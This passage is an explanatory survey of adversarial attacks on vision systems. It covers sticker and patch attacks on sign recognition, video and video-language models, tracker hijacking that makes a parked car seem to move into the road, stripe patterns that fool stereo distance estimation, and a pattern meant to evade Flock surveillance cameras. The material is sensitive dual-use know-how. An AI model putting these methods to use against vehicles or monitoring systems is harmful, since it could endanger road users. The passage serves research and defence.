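An attacker who uses a patch doesn't try to hide the noise. They may change the pixels inside a small area as much as they like but can't change any outside it. An early example is the pair of spectacles that Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed in 2016. The pattern on the frames made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else in photographs taken from the front.

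In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues used EOT to make a patch that works in any scene. The optimisation averages over different pictures as well as different views, and puts the patch in random places. The attacker can then print one patch and put it next to many objects without computing new noise for each.

A patch survives camera noise and small errors in colour better than faint adversarial noise does, because each of its changes is much larger. Noise with a budget of 8/255 on every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture adds up to a total change of about 4,700. A patch that covers 5% of the picture and changes each value by 0.5 has a similar total, about 3,800, but each change is about 16 times as large. But a patch has to stay in view. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers failed much more often when one of them began to leave the picture.

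Patches can also make a detector report objects that are not there. In the same work on YOLO v2, Eykholt and colleagues designed a sticker that the detector would misidentify as a stop sign. The program first raised YOLO's confidence that a box contained any object, and then raised the probability of "stop sign". When several copies were placed on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the sticker's effect was sensitive to its size, its surroundings and camera movement.

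An attacker can also tamper with the camera instead of the object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with a pattern of dots that goes on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter every object they want the model to get wrong.

### Tests on cars from the showroom

Most of these experiments used research models whose weights the attacker had. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition in a commercial car under real driving conditions, even though the attacker didn't have the model's weights. The paper describes this as the first physical attack on a commercial system of this kind.

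A much broader test suggests that such successes are unusual. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in February 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. They used sticker attacks, including RP2, that had already transferred between research models. They computed the patterns on public surrogate models because the manufacturers keep their recognition models secret.

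The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, a success rate of 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Errors in reproducing the attacks are unlikely to explain the difference, because on the original papers' research models the reproduced attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to or above the published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. However, Wang and colleagues also found that an existing attack could work every time against a particular function in a particular car.

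Part of the explanation may lie outside the image model, because these cars tend to keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. The rest is probably poor transfer, which was also a problem when the first stickered signs were tested on YOLO. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who has extracted the model from one of these cars and can run EOT on its weights.

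## How does attacking a video differ from attacking a still image?

An attacker who can edit every frame of a stored video has more freedom than one editing a photograph, because there are more pixel values to change and the changes can vary over time. The attacker loses much of that freedom if the video comes from a live camera, is compressed, or is processed by a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

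The usual target is an action recogniser, a model that takes a clip (a short run of frames) and returns one label for all of it, such as "juggling balls". Such models combine frames in several ways:

- With 3D convolution, each filter covers a few frames as well as a small patch of pixels, so it can respond to a change over time. C3D, a model of this kind, uses filters that are three frames deep and three pixels wide and high.
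- With optical flow, a program first estimates how far each point moves between one frame and the next. A network then classifies those movements instead of the pictures.
- A recurrent network takes the frames in order and updates a running summary after each one.
- A video transformer cuts the frames into patches and uses attention to decide how much each patch should draw on the others, including patches from other frames.

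### More values to change, but less control over them

C3D takes 16 colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels, which is 602,112 values, compared with 37,632 for a single frame. In the earlier linear classifier, each weight was 0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker shifted each value by 0.004. With the same weights and shifts, the attacker can move the score by about 1.5 with one frame and by about 24 with the whole clip.

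But if the classifier averages its scores over the 16 frames, each weight is a sixteenth as large, and altering the whole clip also moves the score by only 1.5. The attacker can still use a different pattern on each frame or leave some frames unaltered.

Noise that changes from frame to frame can become visible during playback. Suppose a pixel has a grey level of 100 in two successive frames, and the noise adds 8 in the first and subtracts 8 in the second. Both frames look normal when paused, but during playback the pixel jumps by 16 levels. The L∞ and L2 norms don't measure this flicker, because reordering the noise frames doesn't change them.

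Compression is another obstacle. Most video formats store a full picture only now and then and record the frames in between as rounded differences, so they tend to discard faint noise that keeps changing. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) describes noise that spoils automatic captions and reports that it survived a change of file format. But that test used FFV1, a lossless format, so it is weak evidence that the noise would survive the compression on a video site. The noise also survived when the researchers blurred the video or halved its width and height, after they had included those steps in the optimisation.

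### Why the noise depends on the order of the frames

The simplest way to attack a video is to treat each frame as a separate photograph. This can fail if the model relies on motion. Suppose a pixel goes from 100 to 110 between two frames. If the attacker adds 8 to the pixel in both frames, the difference is still 10, so if a model uses only differences, its output doesn't change. If the attacker computes a separate pattern for each frame, the differences do change, but they won't necessarily add up to a particular false movement.

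Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much this matters for four models that use 3D convolution. They used the models' weights to attack 1,900 clips that all four models had classified correctly, with a budget of 4/255 for the patterns computed jointly. The clips came from Kinetics-400, a standard set of videos showing 400 kinds of human action. The table shows the models' accuracy on the attacked clips.

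| Model | Same pattern on every frame | Patterns computed separately | Patterns computed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 17.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| SlowFast | 27.5% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| ir-CSN | 26.6% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| X3D | 8.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Patterns that vary over time clearly work better than a fixed one, but computing them jointly adds only a little, probably because these models rely heavily on what the scene looks like. When Hwang and colleagues replaced each clip with a single repeated frame, the models still gave the right label 62% to 69% of the time.

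The position of each noise pattern in time matters far more. Hwang and colleagues took one frame of an attacked clip, with its noise, and repeated it through the whole clip. The noise still matched the picture underneath, but almost every copy was at the wrong point in time, and accuracy went back up to between 46% and 61%. Shuffling the frames of an attacked clip also removed much of the effect on every model except X3D.

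Shuffling is not a reliable defence, though. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) tested many video models in *VCR-Bench* with a budget of 8/255, and found that shuffling raised average accuracy under an iterative gradient-sign attack only from 5.2% to 5.3%.

### Attacking a model that sees only motion

To attack a model based on optical flow, the attacker has to work backwards through the flow calculation to the pixels, but standard flow methods such as TV-L1 and Farneback have no easily computed gradient. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich et al., 2018) therefore used FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow.

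Their model took 11 frames and computed the 10 sets of movements between them. Write iₙ for frame n, Xₙ for the movement from frame n to the next, and C for the loss. The gradient for any frame except the first and last is:

∂C/∂iₙ = (∂C/∂Xₙ₋₁)(∂Xₙ₋₁/∂iₙ) + (∂C/∂Xₙ)(∂Xₙ/∂iₙ)

There are two terms because changing a frame affects both the movement from the previous frame and the movement to the next one. The strongest version of the attack alters the frame with the largest average gradient, checks the label, recomputes the gradients and moves on to another frame if necessary.

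The model correctly classified 74% of stacks of frames from UCF-101, a set of 13,320 videos of 101 actions. An attack with ε = 0.005, or about one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Successful attacks altered an average of just under 3 of the 11 frames.

The same tiny changes transferred badly to models that used other optical flow methods. Accuracy fell only from 69.6% to 62.5% with TV-L1 and from 68.9% to 65.5% with Farneback. With noise seven times as strong, it fell to about 24% with TV-L1 and 25% with Farneback.

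### Altering a few frames and letting the effect spread

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, looked for noise that covers as few frames as possible. With X for the clip, E for the noise and y for the correct label, their attack minimises:

λ · ‖E‖₂,₁ − loss(X + E, y)

The term ‖E‖₂,₁ is the L2 norm of the noise in each frame, added up over all frames, and λ sets its weight. Suppose one pattern has a norm of 3 in one frame and 4 in another, while a second pattern has a norm of 5 in a single frame. The ordinary L2 norm of both is 5, but ‖E‖₂,₁ is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so minimising it tends to concentrate the noise in fewer frames. The attacker can also use a mask to choose in advance which frames to alter.

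The target was an image network followed by a recurrent network, tested on UCF-101. The recurrent network carries a summary of earlier frames forward, so noise in the early frames can affect the model's answer for later, clean ones. The table shows the results for 40-frame clips, including the average change as measured in the paper.

| Frames altered | Clips misclassified | Average change |
|---|---|---|
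| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Adding noise to fewer frames means the noise must be stronger, although Wei and colleagues say that people still could not see it. It also saves time, since one step of the optimisation took 0.09 seconds for one frame and 2.85 seconds for 40. But the effect can fade. In one of four examples with noise on only the first eight frames, the model got the last four frames right again.

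The attack works better on models with memory, but it also works on models without it. When Wei and colleagues altered half the frames, they fooled the two networks with the longest memory every time. Their success rate was 87.3% against a model that simply averages over the frames. Models with 3D convolution are also vulnerable to one altered frame. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, an earlier one-frame attack cut the accuracy of one such model, I3D, from 100% to 0.4%.

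### A live stream with unknown clip boundaries

In a live stream, the attacker has to add noise to each frame before seeing the next one. The attacker also doesn't know where the model's clips begin. If C3D starts a clip one frame later than expected, every noise pattern is in the wrong position within the clip.

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, showed how much the noise that works on a frame depends on the frame's position in the clip. They computed noise for the same frame at different positions in C3D's 16-frame clip. The patterns for the fifth and ninth positions, for example, had an average correlation of only 0.39, where 1 means identical patterns.

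Their solution is a universal perturbation, a set of 16 patterns that the attacker computes in advance and repeats over any video. So that it works at any offset, they rotate the order of the patterns during the optimisation. With four patterns, for example, p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄ becomes p₄ p₁ p₂ p₃. This applies the idea behind Expectation Over Transformation to shifts in time.

They also wanted the model to miss only one chosen action, since a stream of absurd labels would alert the operator. Write Q(x) for the model's score for the correct label of clip x, and pₒ for the patterns shifted by o frames. The attack minimises

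λ · Σ −log[1 − Q(x + pₒ)] over clips of the chosen action, plus Σ −log Q(x + pₒ) over all other clips

for every shift o. The first sum penalises recognising the chosen action, and the second penalises getting any other action wrong. A separate network learns to generate the patterns, which can change a pixel by at most 10 grey levels.

On UCF-101, the chosen action was "applying lipstick". Noise designed for one alignment made C3D miss 84.5% of these clips when it was aligned as designed, but only 68.3% on average over all offsets. The shift-tolerant noise averaged 84%. The difference was larger on Jester, a set of hand gestures that depend more on movement. For "sliding hand right", the noise designed for one alignment averaged 52.4% and the shift-tolerant noise averaged 85.1%. With either kind of noise, C3D still recognised about four in five clips of other gestures.

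Li and colleagues then tried the same pattern on every frame, which avoids the timing problem. It worked about as well on UCF-101, but less well for the gesture "shaking hand". C3D missed 70.9% of those clips, compared with 79.0% under the patterns that changed over time. C3D also got nearly half of the other gestures wrong, which made the attack conspicuous.

The attacker in this work knows C3D's weights and can change the digital stream, for example by intercepting it or installing malware. An attacker who can only stand in front of the camera has much less control.

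### Flickering light

A coloured lamp gives an attacker some control over every frame. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) changed the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, so they needed only three numbers per frame, for red, green and blue. A 16-frame clip takes 48 numbers, instead of the 602,112 needed to change each pixel separately.

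The attack minimises the model's tendency to give the right label, plus penalties for visible colour changes. It penalises the square of the "thickness", which is the average size of the colour change, and the square of the "roughness", which is the average difference between the changes in neighbouring frames. It also penalises sudden reversals.

In one clip of a juggler, the attack worked with a thickness of 3.0% of the full brightness range and a roughness of 4.8%. A smoother version, with a thickness of 7.5% and a roughness of 2.2%, was harder to notice even though its colour changes were larger.

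The table shows results on Kinetics-400. I3D took 90 frames at a time in these tests, so the attacker had 270 numbers to choose.

| Flicker designed for | Model | Clips misclassified | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known clip | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| One known clip | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Any clip | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any clip, at any time offset | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

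When the attack on I3D, a video classifier, was designed for one known clip, the average change was less than 3 grey levels. When the attacker knew neither the clip nor the timing, the average change was about 46 grey levels, which people can see.

Random flicker in a video comes much closer to matching a calculated attack than random noise does in a photograph. When Pony and colleagues limited every change to 20% of the brightness range, their best random flicker made I3D misclassify 48% of clips, compared with 93% for calculated flicker. The √n rule helps to explain the smaller gap, since √270 is only about 16, compared with 388 for a photograph.

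Pony and colleagues also tried the attack in a room, using a coloured LED bulb controlled over Wi-Fi. They set the bulb to about half brightness so that the light could go down as well as up, corrected for the camera's colours, and smoothed the pattern because the bulb could not change instantly. In one example, I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" after a short delay, because the model's 90-frame window first had to fill with altered frames. The paper gives videos of the room tests but no success rate, so it's unclear how reliable the attack is in a room.

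### Attacks without the weights

Measuring the full gradient of a 16-frame clip with two-sided differences would take 1,204,224 queries, or almost seven hours at 20 milliseconds each. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) reduced the number of queries by starting with noise from ordinary image classifiers. The attack divides this noise into blocks and uses NES, the random-pattern method described earlier, to find out how to correct each block. If a block covered 8 by 8 pixels of one frame, the clip would have 3,136 blocks to correct instead of 602,112 separate values.

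Later attacks used the structure of video to reduce the number of queries further. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) alters only selected frames and regions, which cut queries by more than 28% when any wrong label would do. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (2020) uses the movement in the video to guide its search. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) reports that such attacks still needed many queries, and proposes making the noise on another video model and transferring it to the target. It uses copies of the clip shifted in time to make the noise less dependent on the patterns over time that one model relies on.

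### Video transformers and models that describe videos

Newer architectures are still vulnerable to attack. Plinskiy and colleagues tested 19 video classifiers on 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos. The table shows some of the results, averaged over several attacks. The last column covers only videos that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Misclassified after attack |
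|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% |
| Video Swin | 74.8% | 62.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% |
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% |

These averages understate what a capable attacker can do, because they include weak attacks. Across all the models, the basic iterative gradient-sign attack succeeded 93% of the time, while the StAdv attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. TAdaFormer's better result is also uncertain, because attacks on it used an average of almost 19 of the 20 steps allowed for white-box attacks, and some might have succeeded with more steps.

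Many video products build on a public encoder, so the attacker again has the weights of one part of the product. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, used open video encoders such as VideoMAE to compute noise without knowing what the product would do. Their attack pushes the encoder's output for the altered video away from its output for the original, and adds a term that disrupts the consistency between frames. They report that it worked on 24 video tasks, including tests of models that answer questions about videos. Training the encoder further can weaken such an attack, because it changes the encoder's gradients.

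Some attacks on video-language models need only an image model as a surrogate. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) computes the noise on models that describe still images, such as BLIP-2, and uses it to get wrong answers from models that describe videos.

The results vary widely between models. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tested captioning on videos with adversarial noise, using a budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell from 43% to 24% for ShareGPT4Video-8B and from 66% to 49% for LLaVA-Video-7B, but did not change for VideoLLaMA3-7B or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2025. The paper suggests that adversarial training may make open models more resistant, but one failed attack doesn't show that a model would resist noise made with its own weights.

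An attacker can make a model give a chosen wrong description of a video by adding very little noise. In an example from *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), a change of at most one grey level per pixel value made Qwen3-VL, an open model, describe a video of a cat as someone cooking. According to the model's output, the video contained sauce and no cat. The output also included a white chef's hat and a wooden spoon, neither of which was in the video. This is one selected example, so it does not show how often the attack works.

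The effect of the noise also depends on the question the model is asked. In an example from *CAVALRY-V* (2025), noise made a model mistake a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but the model still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly because it could answer that question without the video.

Two papers apply these attacks to more realistic scenes. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) presents an attack meant to make models describe driving videos incorrectly. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) reports that a single printed texture can mislead video models along camera paths the attacker did not plan for.

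## Does fooling single frames mislead a vehicle or a tracking system?

A vehicle usually combines many frames before it acts, so an attack that makes its detector misread some of them may not change how it drives. Lu and colleagues, whose printed stop signs rarely fooled YOLO from a moving car, argued that such attacks would be harmless if the car used a rolling majority vote, which takes the most common answer from the last few frames. They expected the noise to work only from certain distances and to be weakest from far away, so the vote would start with a run of correct frames.

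Suppose the vote covers 11 frames and the attack fools each frame with probability p, whatever happens in the others. The vote fails if the attack fools at least six frames. The probability of that is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 11. If the attack fools 40% of frames, the vote fails about 25% of the time. If it fools 80%, the vote fails about 99% of the time. A longer vote moves these figures further apart. With 101 frames, they are about 2% and almost exactly 100%. Voting therefore protects a car from an attack that fools fewer than half of the frames, but it makes a stronger attack more reliable.

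### Why frames tend to fail together

The calculation wrongly assumes that frames are independent. At 30 mph and 30 frames per second, a car moves about 45 centimetres between frames. The sign's size, angle and lighting barely change, so noise that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Lu and colleagues found that a detector's ordinary errors were quite random while adversarial errors were quite consistent, which weakens their own case for voting.

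If all 11 frames always gave the same result, the vote would fail as often as a single frame, 40% or 80% of the time. That is better for the attacker than independent frames at 40%, but worse at 80%.

Real attacks fall in between, because their success changes with distance. Wang and colleagues measured this outdoors for three printed stop-sign attacks: RP2, the sticker method described earlier; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. Each was tested on a detector whose weights the attacker had. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

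| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 metres | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 metres | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 metres | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 metres | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 metres | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 metres | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

RP2 and SIB worked best from far away, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues expected. At 30 mph, a car travels about five metres in 11 frames, which is one row of the table. Against RP2, the vote would almost always fail beyond 20 metres from the sign and would usually recover between 10 and 15 metres. A car at that speed needs about 13 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The vote would probably be correct eventually, but perhaps too late for the car to stop before the sign.

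### How a tracker copes with missed detections

Many driving systems use a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame, instead of a simple vote. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common design, which works as follows:

1. For every object it already follows, the tracker stores an estimated position and velocity. It uses them to predict where the object will be in the next frame.
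2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes and pairs those that overlap most. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
3. It corrects each estimate using the new box. A formula called a Kalman filter decides how far to trust the new box and how far to trust the prediction.
4. It starts to follow a new object only after the detector has found it in H frames in a row. It drops an object after R frames without a match.

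For video at 30 frames per second, one recommended setting is to start tracking an object after it has been detected for six frames (H = 6) and to drop it after 60 frames without a detection (R = 60). A false detection that lasts only a frame or two therefore never becomes a tracked object, and a real object stays in the tracker's list for two seconds after the detector loses it.

An attacker who wants the tracker to drop a car by hiding it from the detector therefore has to fool 60 frames in a row. If the detector finds the car in the 60th frame, the count starts again. Jia and colleagues calculate that this requires a success rate of more than 98% (59 out of 60) and say that no existing attack came close to that. The best road-test result they cite is 72%, with a car moving at 30 km/h.

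The conversion is rough because a success rate alone doesn't determine how many frames in a row will be fooled. If frames were independent, a 98% success rate would produce 60 fooled frames in a row only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). Real failures cluster, which makes long runs more likely. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, SIB hid the stop sign almost continuously from 30 metres down to 15, but a car at 30 mph covers that distance in only about 34 frames.

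The 98% figure also applies only to objects that the tracker already follows. If the attack works from the moment an object comes into range, the attacker only has to prevent six detections in a row. If the attack fools 80% of frames, independently of each other, the chance that the detector finds the object in all six of any six consecutive frames is 0.2⁶, or 1 in 15,625. The tracker may therefore never start following a stop sign with stickers on it.

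### Hijacking the tracker

Jia and colleagues found a way to attack object tracking with far fewer frames. Besides hiding the object's box, their attack creates a false box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the object and estimates that the object has started to move in that direction. When the attack stops, the tracker searches for the object in the wrong place.

Suppose a car's box is 80 pixels wide and the tracker estimates that the car is standing still at position 100. The tracker accepts a match only if the intersection over union of the predicted and new boxes is at least 0.3. After each match, it moves its position estimate halfway from the prediction to the new box and adds 0.4 times the gap between them to its velocity estimate. In each frame, the attacker hides the real box and puts a false one 20 pixels to the right of the tracker's prediction.

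- After one frame, the tracker puts the car at 110, moving at 8 pixels per frame, and predicts 118. If the attack stops here, the real box at 100 still overlaps enough (62/98, or 0.63), and the tracker recovers.
- In the second frame, the false box is at 138. The tracker puts the car at 128, moving at 16 pixels per frame, and predicts 144. The real box now overlaps too little (36/124, or 0.29), so the tracker doesn't match it.

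The tracker then follows an imaginary car for up to two seconds, while the real car has to appear in six frames before the tracker accepts it as a new object.

The program shifts the false box as far as the tracker will still accept. It then optimises the pixels in a small patch on the back of the car, using one loss term to erase the real box and another to create the false one. This requires the detector's weights and knowledge of the tracker's current estimates.

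Jia and colleagues tested the attack against the YOLOv3 detector on 20 clips, which they picked by hand from 100 random clips in a driving data set. On average, the attack needed two to three frames in a row. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. One frame was enough in 50% of cases with one setting of the Kalman filter and 30% with another.

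In half of the clips, the attack aimed to make a parked car seem to move into the road, which could cause an emergency stop. In the others, it aimed to make a car in front seem to leave the lane, so that the vehicle behind might hit it. The attack needed fewer frames for the parked cars. With the recommended settings, the tracker could keep the imaginary car for two seconds but would lose the real car for only 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 mph travels about 2.7 metres. The unnecessary emergency stop therefore looks like the more serious risk.

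The experiment used only recorded video. The program could compute a new patch for each frame, whereas a printed sticker can't change between frames. The attack counted as a success if the tracker lost the car, and no vehicle reacted to the error. Jia and colleagues suggest using Expectation Over Transformation to make a printable version, but they did not test one.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks on autonomous vehicles harder, but that carefully designed ones still succeed. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) extends this kind of attack to systems that track pedestrians, and reports better results than attacks that target only detection.

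### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars rather than a tracker alone. They named five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from 2023 or 2024, but tested only four and did not reveal which. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. The researchers drove each car at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign, and repeated every test three times.

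Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, each in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. One used RP2 noise computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used SIB noise computed on YOLOv5. Both attacks failed when the two surrogates were swapped, so success depended on the surrogate happening to suit the car.

To test the cars' memory, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds and then took it away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there in every trial. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

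For a car like this, one short moment of correct recognition is enough to defeat an attack that hides a sign. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and write fᵢ for the attack's success rate in stretch i. If the stretches are independent, then:

- chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ
- chance of making the car see a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

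If the attack had a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, the attacker would hide a real sign only 3.1% of the time but would get a fake one into memory 96.9% of the time. Memory therefore makes a car less likely to miss real signs but more likely to accept fake ones.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to estimate how often the three attacks in the earlier table would succeed against a car with a memory. The estimated success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. For noise that had to transfer to other detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB also has a version that creates a fake stop sign, and its estimated success rate was 87.6% when the attacker had the detector's weights and 64.2% otherwise.

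These estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car memorises a sign. The tests showed only that one second is enough, so the researchers averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. By their formula, SIB would hide a sign from a car at 30 mph about 70% of the time if the car needed the full second, but only about 0.1% of the time if it needed 0.05 seconds. The formula also multiplies success rates as if the stretches were independent, so it underestimates the attacker's chance if errors cluster.

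Memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars either. The car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car they fooled had memory. Poor transfer is therefore the likelier reason for most of the attacks' failures.

### From a missed sign to a driving error

A test of sign recognition can't show whether a car would break a traffic rule. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it, but a driver who looks at the road can still see a stop sign that the display has missed. Their test can also understate the danger, because they counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it. If the sign first appears on the display when the car is 10 metres away, a car travelling at 5 mph has room to stop, but a car travelling at 35 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres.

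*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines how attacks that hide objects affect the whole driving system. An attack that hides a sign causes a violation only if the sign stays hidden until the car can no longer stop, and nothing else in the car, such as a map or an attentive driver, makes up for the error. An attack that creates a false obstacle may need to be convincing only briefly to cause a needless emergency stop.

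### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A recent study of such false obstacles concerns distance estimation rather than classification. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that a pattern of black and white stripes can make an autonomous vehicle misjudge how far away something is. The attack affects stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras placed side by side.

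A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of F pixels, an object that shifts by s pixels is at a distance of

Z = F · B / s

With B = 0.12 metres and F = 1,000 pixels, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 12 metres away. To measure the shift, the program has to find the same point in both pictures, and regular stripes make this ambiguous. Suppose the stripes repeat every 6 centimetres, which at 12 metres is every 5 pixels. The program may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 15 pixels, which makes the object seem 8 metres away, or 5 pixels, which makes it seem 24 metres away.

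Combining frames may not correct this error. As the car gets closer, the true shift and the gap between the stripes grow in the same proportion. If the program keeps choosing the same wrong neighbour, the object seems to be two-thirds of its true distance away in every frame, so a majority vote would give the same wrong distance.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The University of Florida reports that an autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern in the right place can cause the error, and so can an ordinary striped fence, without any attacker.

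The researchers tested the pattern in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled site, and the full study is due at a computer security conference in November 2026. The university's announcement gives no success rates and reports no crash, so it doesn't show how often the pattern would cause dangerous braking on a public road. The finding is also about stereo cameras, so it is limited evidence about vehicles that measure distance in other ways. The researchers have developed fixes that make the software handle repeated patterns differently.

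### A patterned car and a roadside camera

A surveillance system can also combine several views of a car, but it does so to record the car rather than avoid it. Flock, an American company, sells roadside cameras that read number plates and record a vehicle's make, colour and type. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, the security professional Bill Swearingen presented a pattern meant to stop the software in such cameras from detecting a car. TechCrunch's *This 'adversarial' pattern can prevent surveillance cameras from detecting you* describes his project, noRecognition, as an algorithm that makes patterns to hide people, faces and vehicles.

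Swearingen covered an old Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. He says the camera recorded the video but produced no alert. The pattern covered the bodywork but left the number plate visible because, as the security blogger Cluley notes, hiding the plate would be illegal. The attack is supposed to work before the system reads the plate, by lowering the detector's confidence as the stop-sign attacks on YOLO did.

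According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian news report, Swearingen developed the patterns over a year with a reinforcement learning system that changed a design whenever a detector recognised what the design covered. According to his project, it ran 31.7 million trials against 11 targets. One target was a detector extracted from a camera that had been in use, and the best pattern made it miss 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). On YOLOv5, the miss rate was 90%.

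These scores come from digital tests that simulated the printing and the camera, with full access to the models' weights, so they don't show how the patterns perform on a real car. A miss rate of 61.7% may also be too low to hide a passing vehicle. If the camera took five independent pictures and needed to detect the car in only one, it would miss the car in all five about 9% of the time. The true figure could be higher because successive pictures are similar, but it would also depend on how Flock's software combines them.

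The public evidence for the real car comes from one test on one camera. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech news report, points out that nobody has published the raw logs, the complete video or an independent audit. The project says it has no single pattern that works on all 11 models. It keeps its strongest patterns secret so that camera companies can't train their software on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. The project also sells patterned clothing, so it has a commercial interest in the claims.

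## How well do defences and newer models resist?

Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked pictures, has the best record of any defence against faint noise. Under a standard attack, the strongest published networks trained this way still label about three quarters of the pictures in CIFAR-10 correctly, while an ordinary network gets none right. Many other defences seemed to do better until researchers tested them with better-designed attacks.

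### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce within the budget. With θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, it solves:

minimise over θ: average over pictures of [ the largest loss(f(x + δ), y) for any δ with L∞ norm up to ε ]

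Mądry and colleagues made this the standard formulation in the paper that also introduced PGD. In practice, the program takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each one against the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It then runs PGD on the next batch against the updated weights.

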